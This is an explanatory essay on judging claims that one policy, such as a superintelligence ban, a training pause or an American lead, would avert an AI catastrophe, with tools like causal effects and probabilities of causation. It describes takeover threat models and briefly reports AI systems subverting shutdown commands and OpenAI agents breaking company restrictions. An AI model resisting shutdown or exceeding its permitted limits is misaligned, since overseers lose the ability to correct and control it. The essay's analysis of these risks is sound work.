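# Would one policy prevent an AI catastrophe? How to assess such claims

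## What do campaigners claim a single policy would do about AI risk?

A single-policy claim is a claim that one named policy would avert a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI), or that nothing else would. "Catastrophe" here covers mass death, permanent loss of human control and human extinction. Several campaigns from 2025 and 2026 make such claims about a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. In 2023, campaigners asked instead for a pause in AI training. Some people who oppose a halt have placed similar hopes in an American lead over China.

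Some campaigners write that a ban would prevent the danger, others that it would reduce it, and a few write both in the same document. Evidence that a ban would reduce the danger may not support the stronger claim that it would prevent it.

### Why some researchers fear superintelligence

Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. The automated training process adjusts hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can edit those weights by hand to install a chosen goal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) builds its case on this fact. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. The MIRI team expects companies to build superintelligence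 before anyone has solved "alignment", the problem of giving an AI system the goals its makers intend.

The argument is that a misaligned system too weak to take power can do only limited harm, and its makers can correct it and try again, but they would get no second try with a system strong enough to take power. Such a system might act against people deliberately, for instance to stop them from building a rival AI, or it might pursue a goal incompatible with human survival. Safety methods developed on weak systems would therefore have to work on strong ones the first time. The MIRI team also expects that AI systems may start doing AI research themselves, which could shorten the transition from weak to strong systems to a couple of years or even months.

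Estimates of the danger vary widely. Nate Soares, co-author of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques is that everyone dies. In *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026), he says a weaker view, "at least a 10% chance of human extinction if we rush", has become mainstream among AI researchers. The 2026 conference version of the MIRI paper, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains some of the figures behind that remark. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if developers build AI that outperforms humans at every task. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at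 10–25%, which includes outcomes less severe than extinction.

Company leaders may believe this and still continue. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has indicated that he takes part because the race would happen without him. The MIRI team calls this a collective action problem, because a company that stops alone loses its place and removes little of the danger. A rule that binds everyone at once looks like the natural answer, which is one reason campaigns focus on a single demand. Another reason is practical, and I suspect it matters a lot to any lobbying group: a legislator can endorse one sentence far more easily than a regulatory programme.

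Many advocates ask for several policies together. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. When world leaders discussed AI at the United Nations in September 2026, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, asked every country to require licensing, hold companies and executives legally liable, halt the most dangerous capabilities, and exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. A reader would have to assess these measures together.

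### Four readings

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe without a given policy is 10%. A campaigner who recommends the policy might mean any of four things.

- **The policy is sufficient.** Adopting it would be enough to avert the catastrophe, so the 10% falls to roughly zero.
- **The policy is necessary.** Without it, the catastrophe would not be averted, whatever else governments and companies do.
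- **The policy lowers the risk.** A fall from 10% to 7% would make this true, and so would a fall from 10% to 1%.
- **The policy buys time.** The danger arrives later. Whether it also shrinks depends on what people do with the delay.

Sufficiency and necessity are independent. An aircraft needs fuel to reach its destination, for example, but fuel alone is not enough. A policy is strictly necessary only if catastrophe is certain without it. Someone who puts the risk without a ban at 10% therefore cannot hold that a ban is strictly necessary, because they give humanity a 90% chance of escaping catastrophe without one.

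### From "prevent" to "while we still can"

ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, makes one of the plainest claims that a single policy would be enough. On its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, the group says of the risk of extinction, "We can prevent this risk by prohibiting the development of superintelligent AI". A second campaign page, *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk*, repeats the claim in nearly the same words. A June 2026 guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, makes an even stronger claim, calling prohibition "a sure-shot way" to ensure that humanity stays in control of AI.

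These sentences get much of their force from an ambiguity in "prohibiting". It can mean that nobody anywhere ever builds superintelligence, in which case superintelligence kills nobody by definition. It can also mean that a legislature passes a law, and whether that law would stop everyone from building superintelligence is an open question that the slogan doesn't address. Further down the same home page, ControlAI adds the missing condition that countries must coordinate so that superintelligence is not created "by anyone, anywhere". The RUSI commentary has a similar gap. It warns about a superintelligent system built inside or outside the UK but asks Britain to begin with a ban on British soil, while the "sure-shot" outcome would need a prohibition that holds worldwide.

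ControlAI's wording changes with the audience. On its home page, the group uses "must", which implies necessity, but writes only that superintelligence "could" cause extinction. The *Campaign Statement*, which it asks legislators to support, is milder still. It calls protection from superintelligence a national security priority and asks for an international "trust but verify" regime, but does not forecast how much risk would remain. More than 125 UK lawmakers support the campaign. Their support is evidence that they want a prohibition, but only weak evidence that they think one would be enough.

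The home page slogan gives no deadline, but some campaigners suggest there is one. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI titled a September 2026 article in *Time* *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. According to a June 2026 essay in the magazine Persuasion that also urges a ban, building frontier AI currently takes an industrial effort large enough to monitor. Better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could end that within a few years, and monitoring might then become impossible. On this account, a ban that could be sufficient if governments adopted it soon would be insufficient if they adopted the same text later.

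### "The only path" and "the only acceptable mitigation"

On 30 September 2026 the Business and Human Rights Centre, which tracks companies' human rights records, published an opinion piece titled *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*. The title claims that a moratorium is necessary, in about the strongest terms possible. It does not imply that a moratorium would work, though many readers will take it that way. A moratorium could be the only option with any chance of success and still probably fail.

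A single paragraph can support two readings. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* calls international agreement "not only possible but necessary", but says its purpose is to "mitigate" the risks, which means lowering them.

MIRI's texts are more careful and need closer reading. Scher and colleagues call a halt "the only acceptable mitigation" for the risks of misalignment and AI takeover. This is partly a judgement about how much danger to tolerate. They regard even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable, and they think the alternatives leave too much of it in place. One can agree with all of that and still believe that humanity would probably survive without a halt, so the phrase falls short of strict necessity. (The authors also describe particular parts of their plan, such as limits on research and a halt that may last decades, as "necessary to a successful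 plan". There they mean necessary for stopping superintelligence.)

The same paper makes a conditional claim of sufficiency. In the 2025 version, Scher and colleagues believed their proposed agreement, led by the United States and China, "would be technically sufficient if implemented today". In the 2026 version, they wrote "technically sufficient to forestall the development of ASI if implemented today", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. The longer wording is better because it names what the agreement would be sufficient for. Forestalling superintelligence is an intermediate goal. They separately list other AI dangers, including engineered weapons and extreme concentrations of power, and think a halt would help with many of these, but they don't promise it would remove them. They also concede that technical change could weaken the agreement and that the political will for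 it does not yet exist.

MIRI's draft treaty makes a more modest claim. In its preamble, published on the If Anyone Builds It website, the signatory states would declare themselves convinced that the measures "will reduce the chance of human extinction". A few lines earlier, they would affirm "the necessity of urgent, coordinated, and sustained international action". The treaty therefore describes action in general as necessary, but says only that its specific measures would lower the risk. This claim about the measures needs less evidence than the other claims here, even though it comes from people who think the danger is extreme.

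### The Sanders bill

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary of the bill, describes several policies, though the title names only one. The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a review process in place. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, which suggests that its sponsors do not expect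 an American ban to address the whole danger.

The bill's definition of superintelligence is much wider than the usual one. Sanders and Casar include any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. They also include systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that merely matches humans is closer to what the MIRI authors call artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which they expect to arrive before superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, on the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors' papers partly support this objection. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, lists "subverting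 shutdown commands" among the banned abilities and also recounts how AI agents at OpenAI broke the company's restrictions that summer. The summary lists the same ability as one the new agency would have removed. Estimating what "a superintelligence ban" would achieve requires settling which of these systems it covers.

The bill's backers are fairly restrained about what it would accomplish. Casar argues that superintelligence "could risk the security, freedom, and lives of Americans". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who supports the bill in a personal capacity, told Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. He called a ban "a positive change for the foreseeable future", which supports a claim of lower risk, perhaps for a limited period, but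 nothing stronger. Cappelletti considered the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The British government considers a ban bill from the MP Alex Sobel the wrong approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

### Pauses, and what followed the 2023 letter

The temporary pause in the Sanders bill, like older demands for a pause, would allow time to write rules. Sanders had already introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress enacts safeguards.

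The best-known request of this type is the open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. It called on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and to use the time to write shared safety protocols. Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, as had more than 15,000 others by that April, according to BusinessWorld's column *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023). The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, wanted a complete global moratorium. According to BusinessWorld, both sides feared superhuman AI in a world with no international rules, but Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could devise such rules so quickly.

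No leading laboratory adopted the pause proposed in 2023, although thousands of people signed the call for it. One of them, Musk, launched a competitor, xAI, the same year. Because nobody carried out the pause, we can't tell from it whether six months would have helped. Companies did make conditional promises: Anthropic committed in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the technology outpaced its safeguards, and OpenAI and Meta made comparable pledges in 2025. Sanders's Senate office, which is not a neutral source, says none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to "pace the frontier" by coordinating a slowdown, and AFP's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026) reported that Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him.

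Current advocates of delay want far longer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay "gives society more time to prepare" and more time to solve the problems superintelligence brings. His co-author Thomas Larsen spoke of spreading development over perhaps a decade rather than one year. How much delay a pause achieves depends heavily on who joins it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that if the United States and China both halted without global enforcement, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

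People also disagree about how much time is enough. Some researchers hope that a short halt would do, because AI systems could perform years of alignment research in a fraction of the time. The MIRI authors grant that this might work in sufficiently cautious hands but call it "an irresponsible gamble", partly because the AI systems doing the research might themselves be misaligned. David Krueger, a Montreal-based AI researcher, goes further, warning in Vennavally-Rao (2026), *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'*, that merely slowing AI development will not avoid disaster. His warning is compatible with a slowdown having some value.

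### The claim for an American lead

Opponents of a halt favour a different policy, which the MIRI team summarises as "race ahead while slowing opponents", citing two essays from 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, in part by blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to advanced chips. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a healthy American lead would leave room to slow down at the critical moment and get safety right.

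The same four readings apply here. Aschenbrenner's argument about the lead is a time-buying claim, and it holds only if whoever has the lead is willing to use some of it for safety. Amodei made a necessity claim in a January 2025 essay, arguing that only well-enforced export controls could keep China from acquiring millions of chips. Like MIRI's "technically sufficient", this claim concerns an intermediate goal. Even if China failed to get the chips, an American company could still build a system it cannot control. Anyone who presents chip controls as protection against an AI catastrophe therefore has to argue separately that the company in the lead would be the safer one.

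## How is the effect of a policy on a catastrophe measured?

The effect of a policy on a catastrophe is the difference between the risk if governments impose the policy and the risk if they don't, with the world otherwise the same up to the moment of the decision. Statisticians call this difference a causal effect. If the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next 30 years is 20% without a treaty and 15% with one, the treaty's effect is a reduction of 5 percentage points. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, from the research institute Forethought, similarly values work against AI takeover by how much the work changes the probability of a takeover.

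The two worlds may diverge after the decision, and everything that follows from the policy counts towards its effect. That includes unwelcome results, such as researchers moving to a country that has not signed. (A forecaster's estimate of the risk *given that* governments sign is a different quantity, because governments that sign may be more cautious in other ways too.)

An estimate of a policy's effect is incomplete unless its author also describes what would happen without the policy. Governments that reject a ban might still pass a licensing law, and companies might slow down together, as Amodei urged in September 2026. A ban will usually look more valuable compared with an unrestrained race than with one of these milder measures.

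### Absolute and relative reductions

A policy that cuts a risk from 20% to 10% and one that cuts a risk from 0.2% to 0.1% both achieve a relative reduction of 50%, but the absolute reduction is 10 percentage points in the first case and 0.1 in the second. A legislator who is told that a policy would halve a risk therefore needs the starting figure to know how much risk it would remove.

People who agree on how well a policy works can still disagree widely about how much risk it removes if they start from different estimates of the risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models a regulated path of AI development on which the chance of permanently losing control of AI falls from 75% to 40%, or 35 points. Both figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. Someone who starts from 25% and applies the same proportional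 cut to the underlying monthly danger ends up at about 10%, a fall of 15 points.

The same proportional cut may not apply, though. People who think catastrophe is nearly certain, as Soares does, tend to think so because they expect alignment to be very hard. If they are right, an extra year of research probably removes a smaller fraction of the risk than it would if alignment were fairly easy.

### No past cases to compare

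To find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks, researchers give it to a random half of several thousand patients and count the heart attacks in each half. Nobody can test a policy for preventing an AI catastrophe this way, because no such catastrophe has ever happened and there is only one world to experiment on.

Even decades of safety under a policy would be weak evidence that it worked. Suppose an observer is evenly split between two views: that the policy cuts the risk from 20% to 5%, and that it does nothing. A safe outcome has a probability of 0.95 if the policy works and 0.80 if it doesn't. After a safe outcome, the observer should raise the probability that the policy works from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. Beliefs about the policy therefore have to rest mostly on other sources, such as forecasters' judgment, models, or evidence on intermediate steps (for example,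 whether inspectors can find a hidden data centre).

### How often a policy makes the difference

A policy makes the difference in a possible future if a catastrophe would happen there without the policy but not with it. In that future, the policy is both necessary and sufficient to prevent the catastrophe. In *Probabilities of Causation*, the computer scientists Tian and Pearl (2000) call the chance of this the "probability of necessity and sufficiency". They proved that the risks of catastrophe with and without the policy limit this probability to a range.

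Let *a* be the probability of avoiding the catastrophe with the policy, and *b* the probability of avoiding it without the policy. The probability that the policy makes the difference is then

- at least *a* − *b* (or zero, if *a* − *b* is negative), and
- at most the smaller of *a* and 1 − *b*.

Suppose the world avoids catastrophe with probability 0.95 under the policy and 0.80 without it. The probability that the policy is both necessary and sufficient for avoiding catastrophe, meaning that catastrophe would happen without it but not with it, is then between 0.15 and 0.20. The lower limit is 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15. The upper limit is 1 − 0.80 = 0.20, since a policy cannot avert more catastrophes than would have happened without it.

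A policy might cause some catastrophes while averting others, and the two risks give only the net result, so the answer is a range. Both columns below are consistent with the same two risks.

| What happens | If the policy never backfires | If it backfires as often as possible |
|---|---|---|
| The policy averts a catastrophe | 15% | 20% |
| Catastrophe with or without the policy | 5% | 0% |
| No catastrophe with or without the policy | 80% | 75% |
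| The policy causes a catastrophe | 0% | 5% |

If the policy can never cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened, the answer is exactly 15%. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It is often reasonable for a vaccine but hard to defend for AI policy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that poorly implemented pauses "could do more harm than good" (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026). For instance, a ban that only careful companies obey might let a careless one take the lead. Better data would not remove the ambiguity, because even in an ideal drug trial, researchers see each patient only with the drug or only without it.

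Tian and Pearl also define necessity and sufficiency separately. Among futures where governments adopt the policy and no catastrophe follows, the policy was necessary to prevent one in only 16 to 21%. Among futures where they don't adopt it and a catastrophe follows, the policy would have been sufficient to prevent it in 75 to 100%. Both figures assume that whether governments adopt the policy is unrelated to how dangerous the world is. An advocate could therefore truthfully say that the policy would prevent at least three quarters of the catastrophes that would happen without it, and an opponent could truthfully say that if governments adopt it and no catastrophe follows, there probably wouldn't have been one anyway.

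Policies and outcomes can have more than two levels. A treaty can be strict, loose or absent, and a disaster can kill everyone, kill millions or not happen. In *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, Shu and Li (2026) proved a single formula that gives the tightest possible limits on these probabilities for any finite number of levels, given experimental and observational data. Better mathematics is of limited help with AI, because the risks of catastrophe with and without the policy are guesses.

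### Policies that work only as part of a set

A policy may make the difference only if other conditions are also in place. In *Causes and Conditions*, a classic philosophy paper on causation, Mackie (1965) considers a house fire that investigators trace to an electrical short circuit. The short circuit was an indispensable part of one set of conditions that were together enough to start the fire. It was not enough by itself, because the house would not have caught fire if there had been no flammable material nearby, or if there had been a good sprinkler in the right place. It was also not necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could have started one.

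Mackie calls such a cause an "inus condition", an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient* for the result. In symbols, A is an inus condition of a result P if "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, but neither A nor X is sufficient alone. For a treaty against superintelligence, P might be that humanity avoids an AI catastrophe. A is then the treaty, X is whatever else the treaty needs to work, such as inspections and a good use of the time gained, and Y is every other way of avoiding catastrophe, such as alignment turning out to be easy.

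Most serious proposals probably have this structure, including some whose supporters use stronger words. In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter calling on AI companies to agree on a shared pace of development. Its signatories describe such coordination as "likely the only mechanisms capable of preventing such a catastrophe", but they also say that it should not replace action by governments. Both statements can be true if every workable plan must include pacing. Mackie pointed out a related ambiguity in the phrase "nothing but X will do", which people use to mean that X is necessary, although it literally means that nothing else is sufficient.

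The effect of a policy such as a treaty depends on which other measures are in place. A treaty might lower the risk of catastrophe by several percentage points if inspections work, but by almost nothing otherwise. An analyst has to state which other measures they assume, or average over the possibilities.

### Multiplying along a chain

One way to estimate a policy's effect is to list what has to go right for it to work and give each step a probability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the total risk of an AI catastrophe is 20%. Of that, 12 percentage points come from the danger the policy targets, a superintelligent system that escapes human control. The other 8 come from dangers the policy doesn't address, such as people using weaker AI systems to make biological weapons.

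| Step | Chance, given all the steps above | Points of risk removed if later steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The policy targets the danger | – | 12.0 |
| It reaches all developers | 0.7 | 8.4 |
| It lasts long enough | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| People use the time well | 0.6 | 3.0 |

The policy lowers the total risk by about 3 percentage points, from 20% to 17%. That is a quarter of the risk the policy targets but only 15% of the total. Even if every step were certain to succeed, the total risk would still be 8%.

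Each probability has to be conditional on the steps before it. The 0.6 for "lasts long enough" is the chance that the policy lasts given that it already reaches all developers. If it does reach them all, governments are probably unusually cooperative, which would also make them more likely to keep the policy going. An analyst who instead asked how long international agreements last in general might write 0.4, and the estimated benefit would drop to 2 points.

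The table also assumes that each step either succeeds completely or fails completely. Suppose instead that a policy that fails at some step still removes a tenth of the targeted danger, perhaps because it slows some developers down. At least one step fails in about 75% of cases, so partial success adds about 0.9 points and brings the total close to 4. The total would be lower if the policy sometimes backfired. Overlap between dangers can also lower it. A world that escapes a rogue superintelligence could still suffer an engineered pandemic a few years later, so the 12 points should include only futures in which no other danger would have caused the catastrophe anyway.

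### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky objects to this style of reasoning in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, arguing that anyone can make almost any event look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. His main example is an August 2015 forecast in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six, and prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 74%, compared with the 25% implied by Silver's method for the two remaining stages.

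Yudkowsky sees three errors in how people estimate an outcome's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. First, the probabilities are not properly conditional. Even people who know they should assume the earlier stages succeeded don't adjust enough, because an imagined success changes their minds less than a real one would. Second, they overlook other routes to the same outcome. Third, they avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so each added stage lowers the estimate, and a motivated sceptic can exploit this by listing more stages.

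*Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue between two fictional debaters about AI risk, illustrates how large the error can get. If a claim with a true probability of 90% is split into two dozen steps, someone who gives each step 95%, which sounds confident, will arrive at only 29%. To reach 90%, they would have to give every step about 99.6%, and few people would go that high.

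The software engineer Jeff Kaufman had used a long chain of steps to estimate the odds that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work, and Yudkowsky singled it out as an egregious case. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman accepts that it is hard to condition on a series of surprising successes. But Kaufman had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and saw no realistic route that the chain left out. Kaufman also argues that listing steps counters the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how much can go wrong with a plan. Businesses use the same method to predict how many people will buy something, and Kaufman thinks it works much better for them than one overall guess.

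Kaufman is right about the mathematics, since the probability that several things all happen is the product of their conditional probabilities. There is little empirical evidence on whether people who multiply probabilities tend to make worse forecasts. Yudkowsky offers two examples, one of them disputed, and Kaufman says it would take many more to settle the question. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, recalled that the project's top forecasters broke questions into steps all the time, but this is one person's memory.

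As a rough correction to the three-step chain above, raising each probability by 0.1 gives 12 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 4.7 points instead of 3. If the objection is right, the original estimate could therefore be seriously wrong, since the corrected one is more than 50% higher. The benefit still can't exceed 12 points, however, because that limit doesn't depend on the multiplication.

The bias can also affect estimates of the danger itself. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, multiplies six conditional probabilities, from "it will become possible to build such systems" (65%) to "losing control would be an existential catastrophe" (95%). The product is about 5% by 2070. With low and high inputs, it ranged from roughly 1% to 40%, and Carlsmith later raised the estimate to more than 10%. The paper discusses Yudkowsky's objection and adds versions of the argument with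 fewer premises as a check. But Carlsmith warns that using very few premises can make it hard to see how many things the argument requires.

That warning applies to the slogan that a ban would prevent extinction, which has only one visible step. Estimating the danger with a single bold guess and the policy's benefit with ten cautious steps will make the policy look weak compared with the danger, and doing the reverse will make it look strong. Using a similar level of detail for both estimates and checking the product against a direct guess would remove much of the distortion.

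### Averting and delaying

If a policy only delays the danger, its effect depends on how risk builds up over the years. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 1% each year. The chance of getting through 30 years safely is 0.99^30, or about 74%, so the total risk over that period is about 26%.

Suppose governments impose a complete halt for the first five years, and that it reduces the risk to zero while it lasts. That leaves 25 dangerous years and a total risk of 22%. If researchers also use the halt to make later AI safer, so that the yearly risk afterwards is 0.5%, the total falls to 12%. Halving the yearly risk without a halt would give 14%. In this example, most of the benefit comes from what researchers learn rather than from the five safe years.

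The drop from 26% to 22% also depends on where the counting stops. If the yearly risk goes back to 1% after the halt and the count runs for 35 years, the total is 26% again. The halt has then delayed the danger by five years without shrinking it. (Five more years of life for everyone would still be worth a great deal.)

A halt in development would probably not eliminate the risk, because existing systems would stay in use and remain somewhat dangerous. Gan calls the danger of having a given AI system in use state hazard, and the danger of advancing to a stronger one step hazard. State hazard builds up with every month of use. Step hazard depends on how far capabilities advance, not how fast. A full pause stops step hazard for as long as it lasts. Slowing down leaves step hazard unchanged and adds months of state hazard, unless safety research reduces both in the meantime.

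Gan adds up the monthly hazards to get a total, H, and converts it to a probability with the formula 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. In Gan's scenario, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything in 18 months. At full speed, H is 1.386, which corresponds to the 75% risk mentioned earlier. A 12-month pause at the start produces enough safety knowledge to cut this to 0.493, but the pause itself adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511 and a 40% risk. If researchers learned nothing during the pause, the risk would be just under 76%, slightly higher than with no pause.

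Gan assumed that each month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, and chose that figure so that the result would match the AI Futures Project's 40%. The 40% is therefore not evidence that a pause works. Gan says that the scenario's numbers are not estimates, and that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. The model is more useful for showing how much the effect of a pause depends on its details. If companies move their freed computing power into safety research, safety knowledge grows more than four times as fast as it does when all the computing power goes to serving customers. A law that required a pause without specifying how companies use that computing power would allow either.

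In Bostrom's models, the value of delay also depends on how quickly safety improves. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, including the longer lives that superintelligence might give them, so waiting has a large downside. The models therefore support an early launch both when safety improves very quickly, because a short wait is enough, and when it improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little. The longest worthwhile delays occur when safety improves at a moderate rate. Someone who also counts future generations might accept much longer delays, but would still need to estimate how fast safety improves.

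A risk limit can make a dangerous policy look safe if it omits the period or the number of companies it covers. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, gives an example of a rule under which each company must incur less than 1% existential risk per month. If three companies each ran at that limit for a year, and their risks were independent, the total risk would be about 30%.

### The policy and the campaign for it

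A campaign for a policy has a much smaller effect than the policy itself, because the policy might pass without the campaign or fail despite it. The campaign's effect is roughly the change in the chance of adoption multiplied by the effect of the policy. If the policy removes 3 percentage points of risk and a campaign raises its chance of adoption from 10% to 12%, the campaign removes 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 percentage points, or 6 chances in 10,000.

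This calculation assumes that the policy would be equally good however it passed. A treaty that barely passes after a final campaign effort might have more loopholes than one with broad support, in which case the campaign achieved less than calculated. Campaigns can also have effects separate from the policy's, such as persuading companies to be more careful or provoking a backlash.

When several groups campaign for the same policy, their individual effects may not add up to the policy's effect. Suppose three groups work on a bill that removes 3 points of risk, and the bill would fail if any one of them dropped out. Each group can truthfully say that the 3-point reduction would not have happened without it, so their claims add up to 9 points. If instead two groups work on the bill and either could have got it passed alone, the bill would still have passed if one had been absent, so their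 individual effects add up to zero.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, illustrates the case of zero credit with Newton and Leibniz, who each invented calculus at about the same time, so neither was needed. Sempere recommends splitting credit by the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages how much each participant adds on joining, over every order in which the participants could have joined. Suppose three indispensable groups produce a result worth 3 points. Only the last to join adds anything, and each is last in a third of the orders, so each gets 1 point. If two interchangeable groups produce the same result, each gets 1.5 points. The shares always add up to the real total.

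The Shapley value is more doubtful as a guide to decisions. Sempere argues that it should guide them, because people who each maximise their individual difference can end up with a worse result together. In one of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. A joint project that needs all the money is worth 15 units, while two separate projects that cost $1,000 each are worth 10 units apiece. If each donor maximises their individual difference, they choose the joint project, where each can claim all 15 units, and the total is 5 units lower than it could have been. But this happens only if each donor treats the other's choice as fixed. If Alice can persuade Bob to switch, an ordinary comparison of what happens with and without her persuasion already favours the separate projects. The causal effect is still the right quantity for a funder who wants to know what would change if they paid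 for a campaign, as long as the funder considers how other groups would react.

Double counting can also happen between policies. Suppose a treaty, an inspection agency and a law protecting whistleblowers together reduce risk by 3 points, but have no effect if any one of them is missing. Three studies could each attribute the full 3 points to a different measure, and each would be correct about the effect of adding that measure to the other two. A legislator who added up the results would expect a reduction of 9 points from a package that delivers 3.

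## What have forecasters said AI policies would change?

Nobody can measure in advance how much a policy would change a risk, so since 2023 several groups have asked experts and experienced forecasters for estimates. Most of the answers are conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. The forecasters mostly expected policies to lower the risk, sometimes by more than half, but expected none to eliminate it.

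### How researchers elicit conditional forecasts

The simplest method is to ask forecasters how likely a catastrophe is if governments sign the treaty and how likely it is if they don't. Forecasters also estimate the chance that governments sign, and these three numbers determine the overall risk. If the risk is 5% with a treaty and 10% without one, and there is a 20% chance that governments sign, the overall risk is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 10% = 9%. A forecaster who says 12% has made a mistake, and researchers can ask them to find it.

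Choosing which events to ask about is harder. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100, then named events that would change that estimate a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening. The researchers turned these into 75 questions with clear rules for settling them. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how their extinction forecast would change if it happened or didn't.

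The researchers then ranked the questions by "value of information", roughly how far a forecaster expects the answer to move their estimate of extinction risk. A question scores low if the event almost certainly won't happen, even if it would change the estimate a lot. The researchers also scored popular questions from forecasting websites, including one about restrictions on computing power, which reached 0.13% of the maximum. A question about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response reached 6.34%. The restrictions question may have scored low because the superforecasters thought restrictions were unlikely, or because their initial estimate of extinction risk was so low that no policy could reduce it much. The score therefore doesn't show that they thought restrictions would be useless.

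McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that their study was small and that forecasters had to give quick answers about improbable events decades away. They also note that they could not separate the effect of forecasting skill from that of prior opinion, because the specialists were all very worried about AI and the superforecasters were mostly sceptical. Larger panels are hard to assemble. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) complained that elicitation is expensive and that few people understand both AI development and the relevant dangers. Some wanted to test language models as substitutes for the experts, but others worried that nobody has shown this works.

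### The 2023 Metaculus workshop

The forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute made an early attempt to quantify the effects of AI policies at a two-day workshop in 2023, soon after the institute's pause letter. About 20 professional forecasters and specialists in AI or AI policy took part, but on average only five or six answered each question. Metaculus published the median answers and warned that they had "low to moderate resilience", so a little more evidence or discussion might have changed them considerably.

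Many of the questions reflect the concerns of that spring. Hobbyists had just released programs such as Auto-GPT, which let a language model prompt itself repeatedly to pursue a goal. Participants worried that such a program would improve its own "wrapper", the software around the model, then use the better wrapper to improve itself again. One possible remedy was to restrict models' access to their own application programming interfaces (APIs), which other software uses to send them requests.

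The participants gave this kind of self-improvement a 90% chance without API restrictions and a 67% chance with them. They gave it a 60% chance if everyone in the United States was also banned from open-sourcing models above a set level of power. These differences may not reflect the policies' effects, since a world that adopts the policies may differ in other ways.

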